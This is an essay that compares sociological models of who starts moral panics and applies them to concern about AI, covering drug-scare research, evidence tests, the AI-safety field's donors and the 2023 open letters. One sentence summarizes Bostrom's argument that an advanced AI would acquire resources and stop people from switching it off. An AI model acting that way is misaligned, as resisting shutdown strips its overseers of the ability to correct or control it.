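# Who Started the Alarm About AI? Grassroots, Elite-Engineered and Interest-Group Models of Panic Applied to AI Risk

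## What a moral panic is, and three models of who starts one

A moral panic is a wave of public fear and hostility toward a supposed threat, out of proportion to the evidence of harm. Sociologists have applied the term since the early 1970s to scares about youth gangs, street robbery, drugs, horror comics and satanic cults, and they still disagree about who starts them. The usual candidates are ordinary people, a ruling elite, and organized groups between the two. Concern about artificial intelligence (AI) raises the same question, since the public, the companies that build the technology, governments, and campaigners and their donors have all contributed to it.

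Who raised an alarm doesn't determine whether it is justified. A fear can spread among ordinary people without anyone promoting it and still be false, and a well-funded lobby can be right. So we can ask who started the alarm about AI without first deciding that it is a panic.

### The definition and its weak point

The sociologist Stanley Cohen gave the term "moral panic" its academic meaning in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of seaside skirmishes in the early 1960s between Mods and Rockers, two British youth subcultures, and of the outsized reaction to the fighting. Cohen defines a moral panic as a sequence of events. A condition, episode or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values and interests. The mass media present it in stereotyped form, editors, bishops and politicians speak out against it, accredited experts offer diagnoses and remedies, and the authorities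 find some way of coping, often an old one. The trouble then fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. A panic may survive only in folklore, or it may lead to new laws. Cohen calls the person or group that takes the blame the folk devil.

Goode and Ben-Yehuda (2009), in their textbook *Moral Panics* (first edition 1994), use five criteria instead. Concern means people worry more than they did about the conduct of some group, as shown by polls, press coverage and lobbying. Hostility means they treat the group as an enemy of respectable society. Consensus means a fair part of the society, or of some segment of it, agrees that the threat is real, serious and the group's doing. Disproportionality means the concern is greater than the objective harm warrants. Volatility means the panic erupts and dies down quickly. Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thinks the list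 leaves out something Cohen cared about, the sense that the bad behavior is a symptom of a wider problem. People in a moral panic say "it's not just this" and go on to talk about the state of the family or the nation.

Disproportionality is the most important element of the concept of moral panic and the easiest to attack. To call something a moral panic is to say that people are exaggerating it, judged either against better data on the same problem or against other problems that do more harm. Cohen was clear that the problem itself can still be real. Goode and Ben-Yehuda borrow an example from the sociologist Barry Glassner, in which American pundits called road rage a plague when it killed a couple of dozen motorists a year, while drivers' blood-alcohol levels caused roughly 16,000 road deaths a year.

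That check works because someone had counted the dead. *Moral panics*, an encyclopedia entry (Fillieule, 2013), relays the objection that researchers have no reliable standard for a realistic level of alarm. The objection is strongest for harms that have not happened yet, because nobody can count the victims of a future catastrophe. A sociologist who calls the fear of extinction from AI disproportionate is therefore making a forecast about AI, and has to defend it as one. The same applies to anyone who prefers the objectivist account, the alternative to all three models, in which concern rises because the harm, or good evidence of it, has risen.

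### The grassroots model

In the grassroots model, a panic starts with anxieties already widespread among ordinary people about a threat that may be real or imaginary. Nobody plans it, and the people who spread the story believe it and act out of fear. Newspapers and politicians later express what their readers and voters already feel.

A rumor in the French city of Orléans in the late 1960s is close to a pure case of a grassroots panic. According to Goode and Ben-Yehuda, people said that employees of six dress shops were drugging young women and taking them at night through underground tunnels to boats, which carried them to North Africa or the Middle East and forced prostitution. The supposed kidnappers were Jewish. The rumor spread even though the police took no action and no mainstream organization or institution vouched for it. It was false and antisemitic, but it arose spontaneously,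 with no obvious claims-maker, the sociologists' term for any person or body that publicly asserts that a condition is a problem and demands action on it.

Much the same story spread very differently in the United States some sixty years earlier. The Hearst and Pulitzer newspapers ran headlines about Asian conspirators who kidnapped small-town women into prostitution, and novelists and a film company took up the theme. In 1910 Congress passed the Mann Act, which made it a crime to help or entice women across state lines for prostitution. Goode and Ben-Yehuda report that nobody found a single case of such kidnapping while the scare lasted. In the early 2000s officials and advocacy groups revived the story. Congress included an estimate of 50,000 trafficking victims a year in a law passed in 2000, but the public took comparatively little notice. The same fear has thus started with rumor, the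 press and officials at different times, so one can't infer who started a fear from what it is about.

### The elite-engineered model

In the elite-engineered model, a powerful group promotes a fear that it knows to be exaggerated, to divert attention from problems it cannot or will not solve. This is the only one of the three models that requires bad faith. The press is very important because it carries official claims to everyone else, but journalists need not be part of the deception.

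The standard case is the British mugging scare, which *Policing the Crisis* (Hall, Critcher and colleagues, 1978) followed over the thirteen months from August 1972. That August, someone stabbed an elderly widower, Arthur Hills, to death near Waterloo Station in London. A police officer called it "a mugging gone wrong", borrowing an American word, and the *Daily Mirror* reported a "frightening new strain of crime". But the crime was old, and Londoners had panicked about "garrotting" (robbery by choking) in 1862.

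The response came mostly from people in power. Judges began to hand out deterrent sentences, and three years' imprisonment became the norm even for teenagers. Editorials backed the judges. Following the courts' lead, police formed special squads and increased patrols on the Underground, and the Home Secretary, Robert Carr, requested figures on an offense that did not exist in law. Judges had been imposing deterrent sentences for weeks when a *Daily Mail* poll in November 1972 found 90 percent of respondents in favor of tougher punishments. In March 1973 a court sentenced three youths from Handsworth, in Birmingham, to twenty, ten and ten years for a single violent robbery. By October newspapers were treating fraud as the new public enemy.

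Hall and colleagues argue that rising crime cannot explain the panic. Recorded robberies rose by 354 percent between 1955 and 1965 but by only about 98 percent between 1965 and 1972, so the steepest rise was over before the panic began. Headlines in March 1973 reported a 129 percent rise in London muggings over four years. Hall and colleagues calculate that this was an average of 32 percent a year, slightly below the 35 percent a year for robberies between 1955 and 1965.

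That last comparison is flawed because they divided total growth by the number of years, which inflates the annual rate, especially where the total is largest. Compounded, the robbery figure for 1955–65 comes to about 16 percent a year and the London mugging figure to about 23 percent, so on these numbers muggings were growing faster. Their better argument is that nobody knew what the 129 percent measured. They tried every combination of robbery categories they could think of and couldn't reproduce it. Critcher, who co-wrote the book, later reviewed the field in *Moral Panic Analysis* (2008) and described the book's claim about street robbery as controversial, which seems fair.

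The mugging scare fits half of the elite-engineered model well, because judges, police chiefs and ministers did lead it. It is much less clear whether they knew the threat was exaggerated, since a judge can sincerely believe that a savage sentence is justified. Fillieule reads Hall and colleagues as holding that such panics are intentional, a way of drawing the public's attention away from social and economic troubles. Their own wording is more careful. They treat mugging as a symbol of the fears about race, crime and youth in a country in crisis, and they ask which forces stood to benefit. They suspect that the police reclassified some muggings as pickpocketing in 1973, which would have made the crackdown look like a success, but they add that they are not "necessarily suggesting a conspiracy".

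The scandal in Boise, Idaho, in 1955 and 1956 is a better example of actual scheming, if one believes the journalist John Gerassi, whose account Goode and Ben-Yehuda retell. Three arrests of men for sex with teenage boys grew into an investigation with nearly 1,500 interviews and talk of a vast secret ring. Gerassi claimed that the city's business and political bosses had launched the investigation to discredit a reformist city government and to expose one rich man in their own circle. By his account, though, their aim was to damage rivals and had little to do with diverting attention.

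People can also provoke a panic for money. Garland cites research on British acid house, a style of dance music, whose record producers did their utmost to provoke a panic about the drug ecstasy at raves because the outrage gave them free publicity. The producers fit the elite-engineered model badly, since they were not a ruling elite and had no government failures to hide, but they did promote alarm in bad faith. Their case is a close precedent for the suspicion that AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous.

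### The interest-group model

The interest-group model says panics start in what Goode and Ben-Yehuda call "the middle rungs of power and status", meaning campaign groups, churches, professional associations, police forces and agencies. These groups act from conviction, self-interest or both, since a claim they believe can also bring them members, budgets or standing. They need the press more than an elite does. Fillieule points out that social movements consist mainly of outsiders, with no direct access to lawmakers and no automatic hearing in the media, so they have to win attention and tend to do so by presenting the worst cases as typical. On this account, the press more often passes on other people's claims than makes its own.

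The sociologist Joel Best's *Threatened Children* (1990) studies the classic example, the American campaign about missing children. In 1981 a stranger abducted and murdered Adam Walsh, a boy in Florida, and his parents became prominent activists. The national campaign that grew after the murder claimed that 1.5 million children disappeared or were abducted in the United States every year. Critcher, summarizing Best, lists a wide mix of claims-makers: the medical professions, activists from feminists to the New Right, grassroots organizations, and local and federal agencies. Congress responded by creating a national system for recording missing persons in 1982 and a National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in 1984. From 1985 journalists challenged the inflated claims, and attention to the issue declined.

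Best divides the rhetoric of such campaigns into grounds (what the problem is), warrants (why it demands action) and prescriptions (what to do). The 1.5 million figure belongs to the grounds. It included every kind of disappearance, while the case people remembered was a child murdered by a stranger. No one had to lie for the number to spread. The parents' grief and the murder were real, and sincere people can repeat a bad number widely when they have no reason to check it. This makes the interest-group model harder to confirm than it looks, because finding an organized campaign doesn't show what motivated it or whether its claims were accurate.

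### Goode and Ben-Yehuda's verdict, and the British reply

By Critcher's account, Goode and Ben-Yehuda consider elites marginal and think the most effective panics combine popular feeling with organized middle-class agitation. The missing-children campaign fits this view fairly well. Polls in the mid-1980s found widespread concern about child safety, strongest among women, the least educated and the more religious. But producing a national statistic or a federal bill takes organizers as well as worried parents.

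The British tradition, which runs from Cohen through *Policing the Crisis*, gives the state and the press a larger role. Police, courts and politicians are often complicit in creating the panic, and the media are sometimes its prime movers. Hall and colleagues call officials the "primary definers" of an issue because their statements set its terms. The media are secondary definers, who translate those statements into everyday language and then present their own reaction to officials as if it were public opinion. If that is right, evidence for the grassroots model needs careful handling, since a newspaper's report of public anger may mostly reflect the views of the people who produce the paper. Garland describes the mass media as typically both the prime movers and the prime beneficiaries of moral panics.

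The two sides have moved closer on the press. Goode and Ben-Yehuda admit that they inadvertently left a chapter on the media out of their first edition. The second edition has one, and they call the media "perhaps the principal active agent" in its preface. They and the British writers still disagree about the state, and part of that disagreement is over what counts as a moral panic. David, Rohloff and colleagues describe the dispute in *The Idea of Moral Panic*. Critcher would keep the term for cases in which elites strengthen their authority by scapegoating outsiders and underdogs. By that definition, there could be no serious moral panic about bankers after the 2008 crash, because bankers are too much a part of the established order. Cohen accepts that there can be moral panics against the powerful, and even "good" ones.

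Under Critcher's rule, alarm aimed at AI developers could never be a moral panic, however exaggerated, because the people most open to blame run some of the richest companies in the world. That settles the question before anyone has looked at the evidence, so Cohen's looser usage seems better. But even Cohen thought that a successful panic needs a suitable enemy, "a soft target, easily denounced, with little power", and a victim with whom anyone can identify. AI developers are not soft targets, and software is an odd folk devil. Of the five criteria, hostility may be nearly as doubtful for AI as disproportionality.

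Another view is that the old models suit older fears. The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in 2001 that moral panics were giving way to anxieties about environmental and biological dangers. He described moral panics as local, often steered from above and seemingly curable, and the newer anxieties as global, often driven from below and without a definitive remedy. Sean Hier, another sociologist, replied that the two are more alike than Ungar claims. Some fears about AI are global and lack an agreed remedy. The claim that they come from below needs evidence, and the kind of evidence that could separate the three models differs from one fear to the next.

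### Four kinds of concern about AI

"Concern about AI" covers worries that have little in common beyond the technology. One is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Because this harm lies in the future and nobody experiences it in daily life, most people learn of it from someone else's argument or from fiction. Alarm about it is therefore more likely to have started among writers, researchers or organizations than among the general public. This does not establish which organizations were involved or whether they believed what they said.

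People can fear for their jobs without being introduced to the idea in this way. An employee can try a chatbot on the week's work and see how well it does, or notice that the firm has stopped hiring junior staff. The worry that machines will replace workers is also far older than AI. Unions and politicians may take up the fear, but it can arise without them.

Opposition to data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models, is more local. People object to a particular site because of electricity bills, water use, noise and the loss of land, and they can raise these concerns at a planning meeting. Someone can oppose a data center next door without having any opinion about AI, and might oppose a distribution warehouse just as strongly.

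Misuse means people using AI to do harm, through fraud, faked images, cyberattacks or help with weapons. It is closest to the classic panics about crime because it has human culprits. Victims of a voice-cloning scam know about it first-hand, but for attacks on power grids or the design of pathogens, the public depends on what security agencies, researchers and AI companies choose to disclose.

Campaigners on one of these concerns also borrow arguments from the others. Someone worried mainly about extinction may talk about jobs because people would rather hear about them, and a residents' group that formed over a noisy substation may end up quoting scientists on human extinction. A pollster who asks only whether AI worries people combines all four concerns, so the total can rise because of electricity bills while people credit or blame a campaign about extinction.

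## What evidence separates the three models

Nearly every scare involves worried people, lobbying groups and politicians making speeches, so a historian who favors one of the three models can usually tell the story so that the group named by that model comes first. The American drug scare of the late 1980s allows a stricter check because pollsters asked the same question every few months while it lasted, and government surveys tracked how many people were taking drugs.

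### The drug scare and the objectivist account

*The American Drug Panic of the 1980s* (Goode and Ben-Yehuda, 1994) collects poll answers to the question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Drugs were not among the leading answers between 1979 and 1984. In April 1986, 2 percent of respondents named drugs, and by August 13 percent did. In September 1989, 64 percent named them in the New York Times/CBS News poll, and the Pew Research Center (1989) reported 63 percent in Gallup's. The figure fell to 38 percent in November and to 10 percent by the following August.

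Answers of this kind measure salience, which is how high people rank an issue against others, not whether it worries them. In 1990 a recession and the Persian Gulf crisis pushed drugs down the list, so some people who stopped naming drugs may have been as worried about them as before.

Meanwhile, the number of Americans using any illicit drug fell from 23 million in 1985 to 14.5 million in 1988, according to survey estimates in *American media preoccupied by war against drugs* (1989), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. In 1979, when drug use peaked, too few people named it as a problem for it to appear in Gallup's results.

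This is awkward for the objectivist account, which requires that the harm or the evidence has increased and that this increase is the reason for the concern. A danger can grow while people worry about it for an unrelated reason. But the account doesn't require any victims yet, since a credible forecast is a good reason to worry about a hurricane that is still at sea.

### Beckett's study

In *Setting the Public Agenda*, the sociologist Katherine Beckett (1994) tested the objectivist account against the view that officials and the press create public concern. For the drug scare, she used 25 polls from 1985 to 1992, taken three to five months apart. She measured public concern as the percentage of respondents who named drugs as the most important problem, and drug use as the percentage of people aged twelve and over who told a government household survey that they had used drugs in the past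 month. For official activity, she counted the speeches, statements and other anti-drug actions by federal officials that network television news reported. For press activity, she counted the network stories about drugs that cited no federal official.

Beckett averaged each factor over the months before each poll. She then used changes from one poll to the next instead of levels, so that two series would not seem connected merely because they drifted in the same direction. She used ordinary least squares regression to estimate how far concern moved with each factor when the others stayed the same.

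Official activity had a coefficient of 1.84 (standard error 0.46). The coefficients for press activity (0.06, standard error 0.75) and drug use (0.01, standard error 0.22) were not distinguishable from zero. Beckett reads the coefficients as changes in the log odds, so one more official initiative a day multiplied the odds that a respondent would name drugs by about six. Official activity still mattered, though less, when she allowed a delay of nine to fifteen months. She repeated the analysis for street crime, using 29 polls from 1964 to 1974, and found that official activity (1.37) and press activity (1.25) were both associated with later concern, but the crime rate again was not.

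The biggest jump in the series came between May and September 1989, when officials averaged 1.4 anti-drug initiatives a day, up from 0.53 over the preceding months. By Beckett's coefficient, an increase of that size should have raised the share of poll respondents naming drugs from 27 percent to about 65 percent, and the actual figure was 64. But that jump was one of the 25 observations used to estimate the coefficient, and probably the most influential, so the match is much less impressive than it looks.

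Her result for drug use is too imprecise to rule out an effect. Given the standard error, one more percentage point of users could have lowered the odds by a third or raised them by half. Drug use also changed little over a few months, so a method built to explain short-term jumps was poorly suited to testing the objectivist account. But that account also fits the evidence poorly over several years. Emergency-room visits involving cocaine and public concern both increased between 1986 and 1989. After a dip in 1990, the cocaine visits rose again, and by 1992 drug-related visits of all kinds had reached a record, while concern had collapsed.

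I would put less weight on the finding that officials mattered and the press didn't.

Beckett counted only the official statements that television news carried, so every statement she counted was also a news story. She assumes that officials' access to the news was roughly constant, but editors may well have given drug speeches more airtime when drugs were already getting a lot of attention. Other researchers find a larger role for the press. Fan (1996), in *News media framing sets public opinion that drugs is the country's most important problem*, could explain the swings in that opinion from 1985 to 1994 by how often the press described drugs as a crisis. Hill, Oliver and Marion (2012), who covered 1969 to 2004, found that presidents influenced the media and the media influenced the public, but found no sign that presidents influenced the public directly. Beckett later gave the press more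 of the blame, arguing with Sasson in *Media and the Construction of the Drug Crisis in America* (1998) that sensational coverage helped build support for the war on drugs.

None of these studies measures motive. Beckett suggests that politicians used crime and drugs to rebuild a consensus against the reforms of the 1960s and the welfare state, but her data can't show that they intended this. Officials who sincerely believed in a drug crisis would have produced the same coefficient, so the study supports the claim that elites led the scare but leaves open whether they engineered it.

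### A different reading of the same scare

Goode and Ben-Yehuda also call the episode a moral panic, with some hesitation, but they think politicians mostly took advantage of a concern that already existed. They don't think speeches alone can throw the public into a panic. They point to the elder President Bush, whose "family values" theme failed to stir voters in the 1992 campaign. Nancy Reagan is an even better example, although they give her much of the credit for the panic. She began speaking against drugs soon after her husband took office in 1981, but the polls hardly moved for years.

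In their account, the news was part of what changed. Crack, a smokable form of cocaine, spread in some city neighborhoods in late 1985. In June 1986 two young athletes, Len Bias and Don Rogers, died of cocaine overdoses about a week apart. American and Canadian magazines published 103 articles on a set of drug topics in 1985 and 280 in 1986. With congressional elections due that November, politicians of both parties competed to propose the harshest penalties.

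Goode and Ben-Yehuda also dispute that the problem was shrinking. Occasional use of cocaine fell, but heavy use increased, and heavy users suffer most of the overdoses. In hospitals followed by one federal study, non-fatal cocaine overdoses rose about fivefold between 1984 and 1988, and fatal ones about two and a half times. Yet they don't think these figures explain the panic, because anti-drug campaigners hardly used them and may not have known about them. The objectivist account is then half right, since the danger was real and growing, but this may have had little to do with why people became more worried.

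Each reading is stronger for a different year. In 1986, crack and the deaths of the athletes were in the news before most of the official speeches, which fits Goode and Ben-Yehuda's reading. The September 1989 peak came right after a burst of presidential speeches, which fits Beckett's. However, concern had already risen from 11 to 27 percent between January and May of that year.

### What order in time can and cannot prove

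Timing is most useful for ruling causes out. Loo studied a later American scare in *Creating a Crime Wave* (2002). The share of people naming crime as the top problem rose from 6 percent in June 1993 to 49 percent in January 1994, while the overall crime rate fell. A gunman's attack on a Long Island commuter train in December 1993 can't have started the rise, because the share had already reached 15 or 16 percent by September.

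Loo thinks the newsmagazines started the alarm about crime with four cover stories in August 1993, two months before newspapers and television followed. That is plausible but unproven, because no pollster asked the question in August and concern may already have been rising when the magazines went on sale. President Clinton was promoting a crime bill that month, and there was a run of shootings in places people thought safe. Either could have influenced editors and readers at the same time.

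Timing can also mislead because politicians may respond to public concern before polls record it. Suppose a member of Congress hears complaints about drugs from local officials in May and gives a speech in June, and a poll records the same complaints in July. The speech came before the poll but caused none of the concern. Beckett tried to address this problem by examining how scares end. In four separate peaks, official activity fell even though the latest poll had shown concern rising, and then concern fell too. However, her figures for official activity are averages over several months. In the autumn of 1989 the two declines overlapped, and by November, in the middle of the period, concern had already fallen to 38 percent. Elections also make the declines harder to interpret, since politicians talk less about crime after an election, whatever the public thinks.

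The answer also depends on what counts as public concern. Hier (2002), in *Conceptualizing Moral Panic through a Moral Economy of Harm*, reports Sheldon Ungar's complaint that when researchers have no direct evidence of public concern, such as protests or boycotts, they use press coverage or new laws instead. Researchers who do this assume that press coverage and public concern change together, so they can't find out which changed first.

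### Six tests

Timing therefore has to be combined with other evidence. The table sets out what each explanation predicts on six tests.

| Test | Grassroots | Elite-engineered | Interest-group | Objectivist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who moved first? | Ordinary people | Officials or another powerful group | Campaigns, professions or agencies | Harm or evidence increased first, and those closest to it reacted first |
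| Do promoters privately act as if they believe the claim? | Yes | No | Usually, though some exaggerate | Yes, and they adjust as the evidence changes |
| Who gains? | Nobody in particular at the start | The elite, mainly through distraction | The organizations, in money, members or standing | Mainly the people at risk; other gains are incidental |
| Is there concern where no campaign has reached? | Yes, wherever the anxiety was already common | Little | Little | Yes, where people can see the harm or the evidence |
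| What happens if the supposed originator reverses position? | Concern continues | Concern fades | It fades if the campaigns reverse, but can survive a government's reversal | Concern continues unless the evidence changes |
| Did money arrive before concern? | No | Often, as official spending or publicity | Yes, and concern grew where it went | Possibly, if funders saw the evidence early |

Private conduct matters most for the elite-engineered model, the only one that depends on bad faith. The best evidence is what the elites wrote to one another and what they did when acting on their stated belief required a sacrifice. An official who warns of a deadly epidemic and hosts a crowded party the same day probably doesn't believe the warning. But people do act against sincere beliefs, as doctors who smoke have done, and a company may keep building something it considers dangerous because it expects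 a rival to build it otherwise. Proof of sincerity would count heavily against the elite-engineered model but do little to separate the other two models.

Evidence that a group gained from an alarm is the easiest to find and usually the least informative, because groups can also gain when the danger is real. Fire departments, for example, get bigger budgets because of real fires. The sociologists Harry Levine and Craig Reinarman, whom Goode and Ben-Yehuda discuss, argued that the drug scare let conservative politicians seem concerned about social ills without spending much on them, and drew attention away from inequality. The elite-engineered model predicts this kind of gain, but showing that it helped cause the scare would require evidence that the politicians expected it beforehand and acted for that reason.

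The closest thing to a controlled experiment is to look for concern in places that no campaign has reached. The Orléans rumor clearly fits the grassroots model, since it spread with no organization behind it. The crack scare fits the model less well, because drugs became the leading worry nationwide even though heavy crack use was confined to some neighborhoods in some cities, and in 1986 only about 4 percent of high school seniors had ever tried crack. Most people must have learned of the danger from the news, though they could still have been right to worry, as people far from a war can be. The test is hard to apply because national television reaches almost everywhere and organizers tend to go where people are already upset.

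A reversal is informative only if it comes while public concern is still high. The Clinton administration's reversal on drugs came too late to be a good natural experiment, because polls show that concern had collapsed by August 1990. By 1993 the administration had reportedly moved drugs to the bottom of a list of 29 priorities, and its drug-policy director had 24 aides, compared with 146 under Bush. It also matters who reverses. If a government drops an issue while campaigns carry on, continued concern is evidence against the view that the government created the scare, but much weaker evidence against the interest-group model.

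The timing of funding needs the same care. In October 1986 President Reagan signed an anti-drug law that eventually cost $1.7 billion. The money came after the first surge of concern but almost three years before the much larger peak, so its timing fits both the view that money drove concern and the view that it followed. Comparing places gives better evidence than comparing dates. If a donor funds groups in some towns but not in similar ones, and concern then grows only in the funded towns, that strongly supports the interest-group model. If concern grows equally in both, the money probably wasn't the cause, however early it arrived.

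### A worked example

A small calculation with hypothetical numbers shows why some findings are much better evidence than others. Each of the four explanations starts with a probability of 0.25. To update these probabilities after a finding, we multiply each one by how probable the finding would be if that explanation were true, then scale the four results so that they add up to 1.

| | Interest-group | Elite-engineered | Grassroots | Objectivist |
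|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Chance of finding that "advocates are well funded" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after that finding | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Chance of finding that "government reverses and concern keeps rising" | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Probability after both findings | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

Advocates' ample funding barely separates the models. The interest-group model predicts it, but the others predict it nearly as well because successful causes attract money whatever started them. The government's reversal is much stronger evidence. If the government engineered the fear, concern should fall when the government changes its mind. Because concern persisted, the probability of the elite-engineered model drops from 0.25 to 0.06. Someone who thinks a scare can easily outlive its inventors might raise the chance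 of such persistence under that model from 0.1 to 0.3, which would leave the model at about 0.15. A different elite, such as a group of companies, could also have engineered the fear, and a government's reversal would be little evidence against that version.

The grassroots and objectivist figures stay equal throughout because both explanations predict each finding equally well. More findings of this kind wouldn't help separate popular anxiety from a response to real danger. That would take a finding that is more likely under one explanation than the other, such as people worrying most where the measured harm is greatest. If that had a probability of 0.8 under the objectivist account and 0.4 under the grassroots model, finding it would make the objectivist account twice as likely as the grassroots model.

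The calculation assumes that only one of the explanations can be true, but real cases are often mixtures. Jennings and colleagues (2017) trace how crime became a higher priority in British policy between 1960 and 2010. They attribute the change to rising crime, a moral panic over the murder of the toddler James Bulger, and the collapse of an established group's hold over criminal justice policy. For a case like that, it makes more sense to read each probability as the chance that a given cause contributed most.

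### From "interested parties spread it" to "it is unfounded"

People often use evidence about who started a fear to dismiss it. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Certain people and organizations spread this fear.
2. They gain from it.
3. People who gain from a claim will make it whether or not it is true.
4. So the fact that they make it is no evidence that it is true.
5. So the fear is unfounded.

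The first two steps are factual claims that research on funding and lobbying can establish. The third is too strong as a general rule. Some people would say anything for money, but many campaigners held their views before they were paid to promote them, and a group caught inventing things loses the credibility it depends on. If the third step does hold in a particular case, step 4 follows.

Step 5, which concludes that the alarm is unfounded, does not follow. If a lobbyist has a 0.9 probability of announcing a danger whether or not it exists, the announcement is worthless as evidence, and someone who previously put the danger at 20 percent should still put it at 20 percent. Lowering that figure to the point of "unfounded" requires a further premise, that nobody else has any good evidence for the danger, and a list of donors can't show that. Philosophers call this mistake the genetic fallacy.

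The drug scare shows that who starts an alarm is a poor guide to whether it is true. Politicians looking for votes said cocaine was doing more and more damage, and the overdose figures support that claim. Medical researchers started the "crack baby" story by reporting that cocaine use in pregnancy left children with many serious defects. William Bennett, the federal drug-policy director, put the number of such babies at 375,000 a year, about one birth in ten. But most of the early studies had not allowed for the mothers' drinking, smoking, poor diet and lack of medical care. When later researchers did, most of the supposed effects of cocaine disappeared. By then, mothers in about twenty states had faced arrest for passing drugs to a fetus.

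So the claims need checking directly. Goode (2008), in *Moral Panics and Disproportionality*, lists some signs of exaggeration: horror stories that turn out to be false, rare outcomes presented as typical, and words like "plague" and "epidemic". For example, a 1967 report in *Science* that LSD damages chromosomes got far more attention than its refutation four years later. Goode also points out that critics of the moral panic concept contradict themselves when they argue both that nobody can measure whether concern is out of proportion and that the alarm about LSD was in proportion. His signs are useful, but they mostly concern how people talk, and people also use alarming words and spread false stories about real dangers.

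A claim's origin does matter when the claim rests on somebody's word. Few people could check Bennett's figure, and few can check a company's account of alarming results from tests it won't publish. In such cases it makes sense to ask what the speaker gains, and to give more weight to anyone who speaks against their own interest. Funding also affects how many independent sources support a claim. Ten organizations that share a donor and rely on the same report provide less support than ten that reached the same conclusion separately. A donor who pays only for research into dangers will get more findings of danger than of safety, even if every researcher is honest.

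The strongest case for judging an alarm false by its origin is an elite-engineered panic whose promoters knew more about the threat than everyone else. If a government's private files show that its own experts considered a threat trivial while ministers called it grave, the files are direct evidence about the threat because of what the experts knew, and they would be just as persuasive if the ministers had gained nothing. The same caution applies to reassurance. A firm's motive to deny that its product is dangerous doesn't make the product dangerous.

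## The open letters of 2023 and the network behind them

Existential risk from AI had advocates, institutes and donors for nearly two decades before most of the public heard of it. Nobody had organized around two earlier warnings. The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1965 his wartime colleague I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that can design better machines leave human intelligence far behind.

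### How the field organized before 2023

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 to build superhuman AI. Within a few years he had come to think that such a system would probably be lethal unless someone first worked out how to give it the right goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge in 2012 and then, with the physicist Max Tegmark and others, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in Massachusetts in 2014.

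Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and sold widely. Bostrom argues that a machine could be extremely capable and still have almost any goal. It would have reason to acquire resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help it achieve nearly any goal. People might get only one chance to give it a goal they could live with. The argument was theoretical, and nobody could have tested it on any system that existed then. Elon Musk recommended the book that August and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

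With Müller, Bostrom also surveyed experts and published the first results in 2014. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports that the median respondent gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. Respondents put the chance that it would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three.

Large donations followed the book. The table lists some of the main ones made before the letters, as donors or recipients announced or later disclosed them. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, mostly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

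| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI, for grants to AI safety researchers | $10 million |
| August 2015 | Open Philanthropy | FLI, for the same program | $1.2 million |
| August 2016 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5.6 million |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, over three years | $30 million |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Georgetown | $55 million |
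| 2021 | Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum | FLI | about $665 million |
| First half of 2022 | FTX Future Fund | Many recipients, for AI and other causes | about $132 million |
| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Center for AI Safety | $5.2 million |

Buterin's gift, which came in cryptocurrency, was more than twice as large as everything else in the table put together.

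In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied the community that this money helped to sustain. They call it an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. Its members recruit and persuade through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers and prize competitions. In the paper's example, a student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models, and spends the evenings reading the community's papers on how to make those models safer. Ahmed and colleagues give particular weight to the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund tied to Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, because its grants expanded the community just before its ideas reached the mainstream. The exchange went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund dissolved.

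This is close to what sociologists mean by an interest group, though cancer research also has its own donors, prizes and career ladder. The mutual reinforcement is more worrying. If the same circle makes the forecasts, pays the forecasters and discusses the results on its own forums, agreement within it is weaker evidence than it seems. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes a similar complaint, that researchers who built their own intellectual ecosystem outside the universities may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults.

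### The two letters

FLI dated its open letter March 22, 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the labs refused. Besides warning about extinction, it asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda and automate away all the jobs.

Struckman and Kupiec (2023) report in *Why They're Worried* that FLI drafted the letter, approached researchers personally, and had hundreds of signatures from researchers and people in the industry weeks before publication. This left so little time after GPT-4's release that FLI may well have planned the campaign beforehand. Early signers included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

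Struckman and Kupiec count more than 50,000 signatures within two months. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors at FLI, gives a figure of more than 30,000. Pranksters had signed as Xi Jinping and as Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and FLI had to start vetting names, so the larger figure probably includes unchecked signatures.

FLI paid for the campaign itself. Buterin had given FLI far more than the Musk Foundation had, but Musk looked like the letter's patron. Reuters reported at the time that FLI's entry in the EU's lobbying register named the Musk Foundation as its main funder.

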